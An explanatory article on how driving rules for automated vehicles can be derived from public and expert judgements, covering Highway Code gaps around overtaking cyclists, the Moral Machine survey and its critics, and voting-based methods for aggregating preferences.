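# Deriving Driving Rules for Automated Vehicles from the Public and from Professional Drivers

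## What a driving rule for an automated vehicle has to settle

An automated vehicle has a system that drives it without a person monitoring. The system steers and brakes, and it makes the choices that human drivers make with little thought, such as how much room to give a cyclist or when to edge out into heavy traffic. Somebody has to decide beforehand how the system should make these choices. A driving rule states what the vehicle should do, or should prefer, in a kind of situation. Traffic law supplies some of these rules. For the rest, researchers, companies and governments have started asking people, through online surveys, public workshops, interviews with professional drivers and ratings of recorded drives. An elicitation is a planned procedure of this sort for getting people to state or reveal the judgements that rules are based on.

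Some automated vehicles already carry passengers. In the United States, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by January 2025, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles from Britain's Department for Transport. Britain had no such service in late October 2026. Uber and the developer Wayve have offered self-driving taxi rides in London since 3 September, but with a licensed safety driver ready to take over, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article from a London law firm. Because the safety driver has to watch the road, these cars fall outside the definition above. The government plans to have all its regulations for driverless operation in place in late 2027.

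### Where traffic law runs out

In the Highway Code, the official guide to using Britain's roads, the wording of a rule shows how binding it is. Breaking a rule that contains MUST or MUST NOT is a criminal offence. Rules with "should" or "do not" are advice. Nobody is prosecuted merely for ignoring one, but a court may use the failure as evidence when establishing liability. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, place law and advice between two other layers. Physics limits what a vehicle can do, and social norms cover what drivers tend to do regardless of the rules. The layers overlap and sometimes conflict. Road users resolve most of these conflicts with common sense, and the police and the courts deal with the rest.

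That arrangement suits humans better than it suits software. Tennant and colleagues' paper is mainly a literature review and an analysis of road rules, but it opens with a few interviews. In one, a computer scientist at a self-driving company said that the law "is incomplete". He complained that questions such as who is liable in a crash are often answered only afterwards: "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!"

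Part of the difficulty for a programmer is the wording of the Highway Code. Under Rule 144, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, nobody may drive "without reasonable consideration for other road users", a legal requirement that includes no number. Under Rule 125, the speed limit is an absolute maximum, and drivers should go slower on bends, in bad weather, at night, or around children and cyclists, but how much slower is up to them. To comply, the programmer has to pick a figure or find some other way of getting the vehicle to slow down sensibly.

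Other rules have exceptions that only a person on the spot can apply. Drivers must not mount the pavement except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency, and deciding what counts as an emergency takes judgement. The two Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, asked in a public consultation whether automated vehicles should ever depart from road rules, for instance by mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit or edging through a crowd of pedestrians. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) report in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* that the answers were very mixed. They also criticise developers and regulators for dwelling on rare exceptions as if the everyday rules were clear, when members of the public wanted to know how the vehicles would handle ordinary things like overtaking a bicycle.

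They have a point, and overtaking a bicycle is a good case to work through.

### A cyclist and a solid line

A car is approaching a slow cyclist on a two-way road with a 30 mph limit. The road has double white lines down the middle, and the line nearer the car is solid. The car can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line and pass with plenty of room.

Invented but plausible measurements show why the choice is awkward. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb. With its right side against the line, the car leaves the cyclist 3.5 − 1.0 − 1.8 = 0.7 metres. In the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, the guide figure in Rule 163 is at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Leaving 1.5 metres takes 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 4.3 metres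 of road, which puts the car 0.8 metres over the line.

Squeezing past therefore falls well short of the guidance, though the guidance is only advice. A driver who did it would not be breaking a legal minimum distance, but could still be guilty of careless or inconsiderate driving. According to the Highway Code's *Updates*, the government added the recommended distances on 29 January 2022, along with an explanation that cyclists may sometimes ride in the centre of the lane, which leaves no room to squeeze past.

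Waiting is lawful, and Rule 163 prescribes it for a driver who cannot leave the recommended gap safely. But a mile behind a cyclist doing 12 mph takes five minutes, compared with two minutes at 30 mph, and other traffic will collect behind the car. Under Rule 169, drivers should not hold up a long queue, and should pull in where it is safe to let others pass. Neither rule specifies how many minutes of waiting, or how long a queue, counts as obstruction.

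Under Rule 165, a driver must not overtake if that means crossing or straddling a solid line on the near side, but Rule 129 lets a driver cross the line if necessary, provided the road is clear, to overtake a pedal cycle travelling at 10 mph or less. The legal text behind this exception, in Schedule 9 of *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016), has the same speed limit and requires the crossing to be both safe and necessary. Avoiding an accident and "circumstances outside the control of the driver" are separate grounds for crossing.

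So the law does address the case, in some detail, and a vehicle still could not drive on it. Several things remain to be settled:

- **The cyclist's speed.** At 9 mph the exception applies and at 12 mph it does not. (A developer might plead that a cyclist's pace is a circumstance outside the driver's control, but that reading would make the 10 mph limit pointless.) People estimate such speeds by eye. A vehicle with good sensors could measure them, and would then need to know what to do about a cyclist who is doing 9.5 mph when the pass begins and 10.5 mph halfway through.
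- **Necessity.** A car that can scrape by with a gap of 0.7 metres does not strictly need to cross the line in order to pass. It needs to cross only if 1.5 metres is the smallest acceptable gap, so an advisory figure ends up deciding whether a legal exception applies. That seems the sensible reading, but neither text spells it out.
- **A clear road.** Suppose the car passes at 25 mph a cyclist doing 9 mph, and has to gain 30 metres on the bicycle from pulling out to pulling back in. This takes about 4.2 seconds, in which the car covers 47 metres and an oncoming car at 30 mph covers 56. The two would meet if they began 103 metres apart. A safe pass needs more than that, and how much more depends on how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a few minutes.

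A human driver settles all of this in a second or two, and differently on different days. In 2019, researchers writing with a company that develops self-driving cars called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions, including when a vehicle may cross a central line to get round an obstruction. Tennant and colleagues see the appeal of such a code, since regulators could for the first time enforce exact minimum passing distances. But they worry that it would harden rules that are now soft and impose one standard on very different places, and that engineers would do this in the language of technical standards, which few outsiders follow. Millions of drivers each make slightly different choices about cyclists, whereas a company's software can repeat a single choice across every car it runs. This makes it more important to get the choice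 right and strengthens the case for asking more people about it.

### Principles, rules and verdicts

What to ask them for is less obvious than it sounds, because people can supply judgements at three levels of detail.

A principle is a general statement, such as "a vehicle should not endanger a cyclist to save its passengers time". Most people would probably agree with that. It more or less rules out squeezing past the cyclist at 0.7 metres, but it doesn't help the vehicle choose between waiting and crossing when both look safe.

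A rule for a kind of situation is more specific. For example, a vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, on a road with a solid line, might be required to cross the line if the road is clear for 200 metres and the gap to the cyclist will be at least 1.5 metres, and otherwise to wait. An engineer can implement this rule, but the people who propose it have to imagine every case it will cover, including a cyclist who wobbles or a side road 150 metres ahead, and they will miss some.

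A verdict is a judgement about one particular manoeuvre. For example, someone watches a recording of a car passing a cyclist and says that it went too close, or sees two ways of passing and says which is better. Verdicts are easy to give, even for people who could never state a rule. But a verdict doesn't explain why the viewer reached it. A viewer who disliked the pass may have objected to the gap, the speed or an oncoming van. Someone has to generalise from many verdicts to cover a situation that no viewer has seen.

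Developers can build all three into a vehicle, in different ways. The planner, the part of the software that chooses what to do next, typically compares several possible trajectories, each describing the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. The most direct way is to write a constraint, such as one that makes the planner reject any trajectory that passes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare, however much time it would save. Of the three, rules are best suited to this method. When every available trajectory breaks some constraint, developers need an order of priority among the rules, which a rulebook adds.

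A softer alternative is for the planner to add up penalties for each option and choose the one with the lowest total. In the cyclist case, it might penalise each second of delay, each metre by which the gap falls short of 1.5 metres, and each second spent over the line. In the table below, waiting delays the car by a minute, squeezing past leaves the gap 0.8 metres short, and crossing puts the car over the line for 4 seconds. All the weights are made up, and each second of delay adds 1 point throughout.

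| Weights | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per metre short, 10 per second over the line | 60 | 80 | 40 | Cross |
| 100 per metre short, 20 per second over the line | 60 | 80 | 80 | Wait |
| 50 per metre short, 20 per second over the line | 60 | 40 | 80 | Squeeze past |

The road and the cyclist are the same in every row, so all of the moral and practical judgement lies in the choice of weights. An engineer can base that choice on a principle, such as that a cyclist's safety should weigh far more than a minute's delay. An engineer can also use people's verdicts, adjusting the weights until the planner selects the manoeuvres that people preferred.

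Verdicts can also serve as training data. A learning system receives many examples of driving that people have marked as good or bad, and adjusts itself until its choices resemble the good ones. This can capture distinctions that people recognise but cannot put into words. However, because nobody writes down a rule or a weight, an outsider can't simply look up what the system will do behind a cyclist at 11 mph.

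### Whom to ask, and how to judge the answers

The judgements come from two broad sources: the public, including people who never drive, and people who drive, teach driving or examine drivers for a living. The British government has used both for its safety principles. According to *Automated vehicles*, it commissioned public workshops, and two of its agencies adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles.

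The argument for deriving driving rules from the public is that its members bear the consequences. The cyclist in the example takes most of the physical risk, the passengers and the queue behind take the delay, and no technical fact determines how to weigh the risk against the delay. But ordinary drivers may not be good judges of driving. Tennant and colleagues cite surveys in which most drivers rate themselves as better than average, and find little agreement on what a good driver is. Examiners and instructors have watched many people overtake, and can probably tell sooner than most people when a pass is going to end badly. However, they have no public mandate to decide how long a queue should wait for a bicycle, and people who spend their working lives in cars may see the road mainly from a driver's point of view.

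Three tests help in comparing methods that draw on these sources. The first, **democratic input**, is the extent to which the people affected by a rule, inside or outside the vehicle, had a real part in making it. Even a survey of a million people falls short if it leaves out most cyclists, and so does a workshop whose participants are heard but have no effect on the rule.

**Expertise** is how well the people judging can use their knowledge of driving to foresee the results of a manoeuvre. It includes knowing how far a car travels while overtaking, or how cyclists react to a pothole. It does not give them special authority to decide how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth.

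**Consistency** is the extent to which the judgements agree. The same person should give the same answer to the same question a week later. Different people should give similar answers, or at least differ in ways that someone can explain. The answers should also fit together. If someone prefers waiting to crossing, crossing to squeezing past, and squeezing past to waiting, the vehicle has no preferred option to follow. Consistency is the easiest of the tests to measure and to overrate, since drivers who all pass cyclists too closely will still agree with each other.

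## Collecting public judgements of unavoidable crashes

The largest collection of public judgements about automated vehicles concerns crash dilemmas, which most drivers never face. In these situations, someone will be harmed whatever the vehicle does, and the only choice is who. Crash dilemmas suit mass surveys because anyone can answer with a click, without knowing how to drive. Researchers seeking a million judgements about overtaking cyclists would have to take the same steps and would face many of the same problems.

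The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The site opened in June 2016, and the data run to December 2017.

### How the website generated its dilemmas

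A study of this kind begins with a list of attributes, which are features of a crash scenario that researchers can vary and that might influence people's judgements. The Moral Machine had nine. Six describe the potential victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve or stay on course to spare a group, whether the group is passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally or against the signal.

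Most surveys vary only two or three attributes, because each added attribute multiplies the number of possible scenarios. The Moral Machine had about 26 million, too many to ask about individually, so a program drew scenarios at random within constraints. Awad and colleagues describe the procedure in their supplementary material. For a gender dilemma, the program first picked a number from one to five, then drew that many matched pairs. If the number was three, the pairs might be a man and a woman, a boy and a girl, and a male and a female athlete. The program put the males on one side and the females on the other, so the groups differed only in gender. For a species dilemma, each pair consisted of a pet and a human of any kind. This gives 791 possible line-ups for gender and 193,038 for species. The program then set the three features of the situation at random, and might put the females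 in the car and the males on the crossing.

It used 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, but none was a cyclist.

Visitors answered in sessions of 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six attributes of the victims and one entirely random. At the end they saw how their choices compared with everyone else's and could share the result on social media, which probably did a lot to spread the site. They could also fill in a survey about themselves. Hardly anyone would have seen the same dilemma twice, so finding out whether people would stick to their answers would take a study that repeats its questions.

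### Calculating the effect of one attribute

The researchers used the average marginal component effect to measure how much each attribute affected people's choices. For age, this is the probability that people spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older one, averaged over everything else that the program varied.

In a small invented study, a car is about to hit one of two pedestrians, a child or an elderly person. The study randomly varies which of them is in the car's path and which is crossing against the signal. This makes four versions, and 100 people judge each one.

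| In the car's path | Crossing against the signal | Spare the child | Spare the elderly person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 55 | 45 |
| Child | Elderly person | 80 | 20 |
| Elderly person | Child | 65 | 35 |
| Elderly person | Elderly person | 90 | 10 |

In total, 290 of the 400 people (72.5%) spare the child and 110 (27.5%) spare the elderly person. The effect of age is 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45.

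The same answers also give the effect of obeying the signal. The law-abiding person is the elderly one in the first and third rows and the child in the other two, so people spare that person 45 + 80 + 35 + 90 = 250 times, or 62.5% of the time. The effect is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. People choose to stay on course, which spares whoever is not in the path, 45 + 20 + 65 + 90 = 220 times, an effect of 0.10. The Moral Machine could study nine attributes at once because each answer helps estimate several effects.

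It requires random variation. If the child had always been the one obeying the signal, only the second and fourth rows would exist, and 85% of people would spare the child. The effect of age would then look like 0.70, but part of that would be the effect of the signal.

An average also leaves out information that matters to anyone writing a rule. The gap between child and elderly person is 0.10 in the first row and 0.80 in the last, and no row has the average gap of 0.45. The average also doesn't show how many people hold the preference. It would be 0.45 if the public were deeply split, with 72.5% always sparing the child and the rest never doing so, but also if 45% always spared the child and the other 55% had no preference and chose at random.

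### What visitors chose, and where

Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survived, visitors must have chosen the younger one about three times in four. They had a moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally. They had weaker but still clear preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

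Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared. The girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than the adult's. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

Almost half a million respondents gave enough personal details for the researchers to compare groups. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion all made little difference, and none of them reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly.

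Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated all nine effects for each, put them on a common scale, and had a clustering procedure group the countries with the most similar profiles. Three large clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries. Scandinavia and the Commonwealth countries form groups of their own within it.
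- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other countries in the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young is much weaker here, and so is the preference for higher status.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young, for women, for the fit and for higher status are stronger, and the preference for humans over pets is much weaker.

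All three clusters shared the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for the law-abiding to about the same extent, but respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who cross illegally. The authors suggest that these respondents are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. Respondents in more unequal countries favoured higher-status characters more strongly.

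The authors are encouraged by the relative agreement across broad regions, but the remaining differences are a problem for manufacturers. A car that drives from Germany into France moves from the Western cluster to the Southern one, and few people would want the priority its software gives to pets and elderly people to change at the border. If attitudes to jaywalking reflect the traffic that people grew up with, judgements from one country are also poor evidence of what people in another would accept.

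### Approving of a car and buying one

People's answers also depend on the role in which they answer. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents, with 182 to 451 participants each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

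In the third survey, participants imagined being in the car with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would minimise casualties and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. So participants would like other people to have cars that minimise casualties, but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person is tempted to opt out.

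Participants did not want the usual remedy, a law that binds everyone. Average support for legally enforced sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law could delay the spread of a safer technology, and that the delay might cause more deaths than the law prevented. They also warn that these were early opinions on a new issue and might not last.

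The samples were small, the participants earned 25 cents each, and nobody could buy such a car in 2015. The first driverless services have also been robotaxis, whose passengers have no say in the programming, so it is now mainly the operator who may be tempted to favour the people inside. Some researchers still study buyers. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) describes a choice experiment in which 1,032 Koreans weighed a car's crash programming against its safety performance and who is liable for accidents. That is closer to how people shop than a question about sacrifice alone. A survey has to specify whether people are answering as citizens or as customers, because they may well favour a different rule in each role.

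### Who answered, and what the pictures left out

The Moral Machine collected judgements from people who found the site and chose to play, rather than from a drawn sample. Among those who gave their details, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. To check how this affected the American results, Awad and colleagues reweighted respondents to match a national census survey on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians.

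Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers have measured. A 60-year-old woman who seeks out a website about driverless car crashes may not think like other women her age. The authors say that their respondents are probably close to the tech-savvy people who will adopt driverless cars early, and that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. Even with two million participants, this is a serious gap on the test of democratic input, because many of the people whom a vehicle might hit will never be early adopters.

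A different problem is that every outcome in the pictures is certain. The group that the car hits will die, and the other will live. Real vehicles have to act on probabilities, and a preference about certain deaths can lead to worse decisions when software applies it to risks. Suppose a car will hit two pedestrians if it stays on course and one if it swerves. Each of the two has a 5% chance of dying, and the single pedestrian has a 20% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 if the car stays on course and 0.2 if it swerves. A rule to spare the larger group, which follows from one of the strongest preferences in the data, would make the car swerve and double the expected deaths. The researchers left out uncertainty to keep the study manageable and acknowledge that this was unrealistic.

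They also assumed that the car can identify everyone involved, although no sensor can pick out a doctor, a criminal or a woman in early pregnancy. The effects were larger among visitors who had clicked for a written description, which suggests that some of the others could not tell from the drawings who the people were.

Whether a vehicle should use such information if it had it is a separate question. Awad and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others and do not suggest that vehicles should discriminate on any of these grounds. Age is the hard case because a vehicle may well be able to tell a child from an adult by size. It also has good reason to do so, since children run into the road and drivers should slow down around them under the Highway Code. Using age to decide how carefully to drive is uncontroversial, but Moral Machine participants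 were judging its use in deciding whom to hit.

### When people can choose equal treatment

Participants in the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore gender, since every answer meant killing one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country, how developers should program cars. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

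With two options, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. This eases the concern about self-selection, at least for these two countries and for the general pattern. With three options, the preferences for particular kinds of people mostly disappeared. For example, 87.7% of participants saved women when they had to choose between men and women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

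The third option may have been popular only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, it was reworded to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans would rather allow on the road a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, than one that also considers those people's personal features.

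Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment in which the Moral Machine makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that how researchers measure preferences affects what they find, but they object to the wording of the third option. They argue that it could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which few would find attractive. They also point out that more neutral wording in the second study lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

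The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session, one for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used them, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. For gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, the most common answer was equal treatment, consistent with the weak effects in the main experiment. Only social status changed clearly, as people who had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas said on the slider that the car should treat both alike.

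The sliders are weaker evidence than one might expect from their numbers, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answer, and every visitor had just decided who should die in 13 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, which partly addresses these concerns.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. People reject discrimination by gender and status when given the option to do so. The main disagreement is about age, and a more recent study complicates it. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that telling a car to treat people equally does not settle what it should do. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, the car cannot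 decide between them just by ignoring gender. It still needs a rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two from one crash to the next. All three are impartial, but only a random choice gives the two people an equal chance.

They offered 102 participants one of these rules at a time as the third option. Participants chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. They were impartial about gender in 90% of cases and about status in 74%, but about age in only 41%. In the other 59%, they wanted to save the child. The sample is small, and the paper says that different wording makes its result on age hard to compare with earlier ones.

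| Source | Choices on offer | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, dilemmas | Spare the younger or the older group | Younger group about three times in four |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Also: treat both equally | 77% for equal treatment |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Also: decide without considering personal features | 61% for ignoring age |
| Awad and colleagues, sliders | Any point from one preference to the other | Clear lean towards the young |
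| Paulo and colleagues | Also: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate | 41% for the impartial rule |

A developer could pick a row to support almost any policy on age, but not on gender, because people who can choose impartiality do so by a wide margin in every version.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole Moral Machine in 2025 or 2026, although researchers keep reusing its parts. Some have built a voting system on its data. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, laboratory participants responded to the original pictures and then saw what an AI had supposedly chosen. This experiment did not test the 2018 findings. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave language models 10,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas, calculated the nine effects for each model, and measured how far these were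 from the human averages. A model scores well by matching the answers of people who had no option to treat everyone equally.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how people discuss a crash dilemma with an AI teammate, includes an option to treat everyone equally and calls this current best practice. But it equates equal treatment with choosing at random, the confusion Paulo and colleagues warn about.

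### A ruling on personal characteristics

In 2017, before the survey results were published, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines on the ethical choices of automated vehicles. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. It leaves open whether a vehicle may sacrifice a few people to save many, and states that the parties who create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

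Public opinion fits Rule 7 well, and would support going further than the commission did on sparing more people over fewer. Rule 9 matches what people choose on gender and status when they have the option, but again conflicts with public opinion on age. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that refuses to let cars favour children has to explain why, and has to expect a backlash when an automated vehicle kills a child to spare an adult. They do not argue that governments should give way to the public on this.

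It seems reasonable for the government to use survey data to learn where it will have to defend the commission's rule. The rule rests on a principle of equal worth, and a majority preference for saving the child does not refute it, any more than a majority could make it acceptable to sort victims by race.

### Whether crash dilemmas are the right cases

Some critics think researchers should have spent their effort elsewhere. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that the harder ethical questions arise in mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. (The trolley is the runaway tram in the thought experiment that crash dilemmas draw on.) A programmer has to specify how much the car slows down, which means trading pedestrians' safety against everyone's journey time, and every car running the software will repeat that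 choice. Ricci and colleagues made much the same criticism of developers and regulators.

Crash dilemmas are also far-fetched from an engineering standpoint, because they assume a car with too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose its victim. In *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) argues that the project drew attention away from how people and companies should share responsibility for crashes, including those of partly automated cars. She considers this a major loss for society and policymaking.

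Defenders' first reply is that rare dilemmas will still occur. Bonnefon and colleagues expect them because millions of vehicles will be on the road, and point out that the software needs some rule for them in any case. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how rare they are, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. So a vehicle needs a rule, but the rule could be very simple. "Brake hard and stay in the lane" does not require ranking victims, and staying on course was also the most popular impartial rule among Paulo and colleagues' participants.

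Awad and colleagues' better argument is that even when harm is merely possible, a vehicle has to decide how to divide the risk among the people on the road. For example, a car that moves further out to overtake a cyclist gives the cyclist more room but brings its own passengers closer to oncoming traffic. To use invented figures, an extra 20 centimetres might, over 100 million such passes, reduce cyclists' deaths from six to three and raise passengers' deaths from one to two. Almost certainly nobody would die on any single pass, but whoever chose the extra distance would have accepted one more passenger's death overall in exchange for three fewer among cyclists. On this view, a crash dilemma is an ordinary decision about risk with the probabilities removed, and people's answers reveal the principle they would want the car to follow.

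The Moral Machine's data are least helpful on how to share risk. Its scenarios had certain outcomes and no cyclists. The attribute that matters most for sharing risk, whether someone is inside or outside the vehicle, had one of the smallest effects, and its effect was the only one that did not hold up when the researchers reweighted the American sample. The social dilemma surveys are more relevant because they varied how many lives a passenger's sacrifice would save, but participants answered differently as citizens than as buyers.

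Other researchers have started to ask about ordinary traffic. *Goodness behind a wheel* examines moral judgements in realistic traffic simulations that vary the character of the people involved, their actions and the outcomes. It also notes growing support for combining lay people's intuitions with expert judgement.

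## Combining many people's choices into one rule

People would disagree about how a vehicle should pass a cyclist, and collecting more answers would not resolve the disagreement. Someone therefore has to choose an aggregation procedure, which is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or rule. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, can fail even when every voter has a clear and consistent opinion.

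### A vote without a winner

Take the car behind the slow cyclist again, which can wait, cross the solid line or squeeze past. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Cross | Squeeze past |
| 2 | Cross | Squeeze past | Wait |
| 3 | Squeeze past | Wait | Cross |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer waiting to crossing, groups 1 and 2 prefer crossing to squeezing past, and groups 2 and 3 prefer squeezing past to waiting. Each vote goes two to one, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. With these three rankings, the cycle persists even if the groups differ in size, as long as each contains less than half of the voters.

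Holding the votes one after another produces an arbitrary winner, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the manoeuvre. If the first vote is between waiting and crossing, waiting wins and then loses to squeezing past. If it is between crossing and squeezing past, crossing wins and then loses to waiting. If it is between squeezing past and waiting, squeezing past wins and then loses to crossing.

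### Scoring the options

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) avoid cycles by giving every option a score. They built their system from 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons (choices of the better of two options) made by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors.

The system describes each option by a list of features. There are 23 in this case: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many there are in total. Each voter has a weight for every feature. An option's score for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights:

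score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

People don't always choose the option that scores higher for them, so the model adds bell-shaped random noise to each score. The probability that the voter chooses option x over option z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.2 gives 88%. To fit the model to a voter, a program searches for the weights that make that voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

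The researchers next average everyone's weights. They do this beforehand because a car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to decide and cannot run 1.3 million separate models. The table below applies the method to the cyclist example, with two invented voters. The options are still a minute's delay, a gap 0.8 metres short, or 4 seconds over the line.

| | Weight per minute of delay | Weight per metre short | Weight per second over the line | Score: wait | Score: squeeze past | Score: cross |
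|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | −1 | −2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Second voter | −0.5 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Average | −0.75 | −2.5 | −0.2 | −0.75 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

The first voter prefers crossing to waiting by 0.6 points and the second prefers waiting by 0.7, so the average narrowly favours waiting. In a new case, the car calculates each option's features, applies the average weights and chooses the option with the highest score. If waiting took two minutes instead of one, its score would fall to −1.5 and the car would cross, even if neither voter had judged that case. In Noothigattu and colleagues' design, the car uses the scores only when it cannot technically avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

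Cycles disappear because each option has a single number, and numbers can always be put in order. If each of the three groups above gave its options 2, 1 and 0 points, every option would average 1. The slightest difference in how strongly the groups held their preferences would then decide the outcome.

The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a voter whose answers follow a strict pattern gets large weights and one who wavers gets small ones. People who answer predictably therefore influence the average more, though they may not be the people who care most.

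### What the theorem guarantees

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters under their model. Their proof depends on a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

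This condition is hard to meet. In the three-group example, waiting beats crossing by two to one but does not swap-dominate it, because a third of the voters rank crossing first, squeezing past second and waiting last, and nobody has the same ranking with crossing and waiting swapped. No option in the example swap-dominates any other.

Under the averaged model, however, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the rest. The theorem guarantees that this option wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count, which gives an option points for its position in each voter's ranking. The car can therefore choose the highest-scoring option without holding a vote.

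A second theorem shows that, under the averaged model, the winner of the Borda count never changes when losing options become unavailable. Without that model, the winner can change. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable and the remaining three options are scored from 2 down to 0, y wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x or y. A vehicle whose possible trajectories change from moment to moment could therefore switch between manoeuvres for no good reason.

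Both guarantees apply to the votes that the averaged model implies, in which opinions spread evenly around a single centre. If the public is really split into two opposed camps, the guarantees still hold for the model but reveal little about the public.

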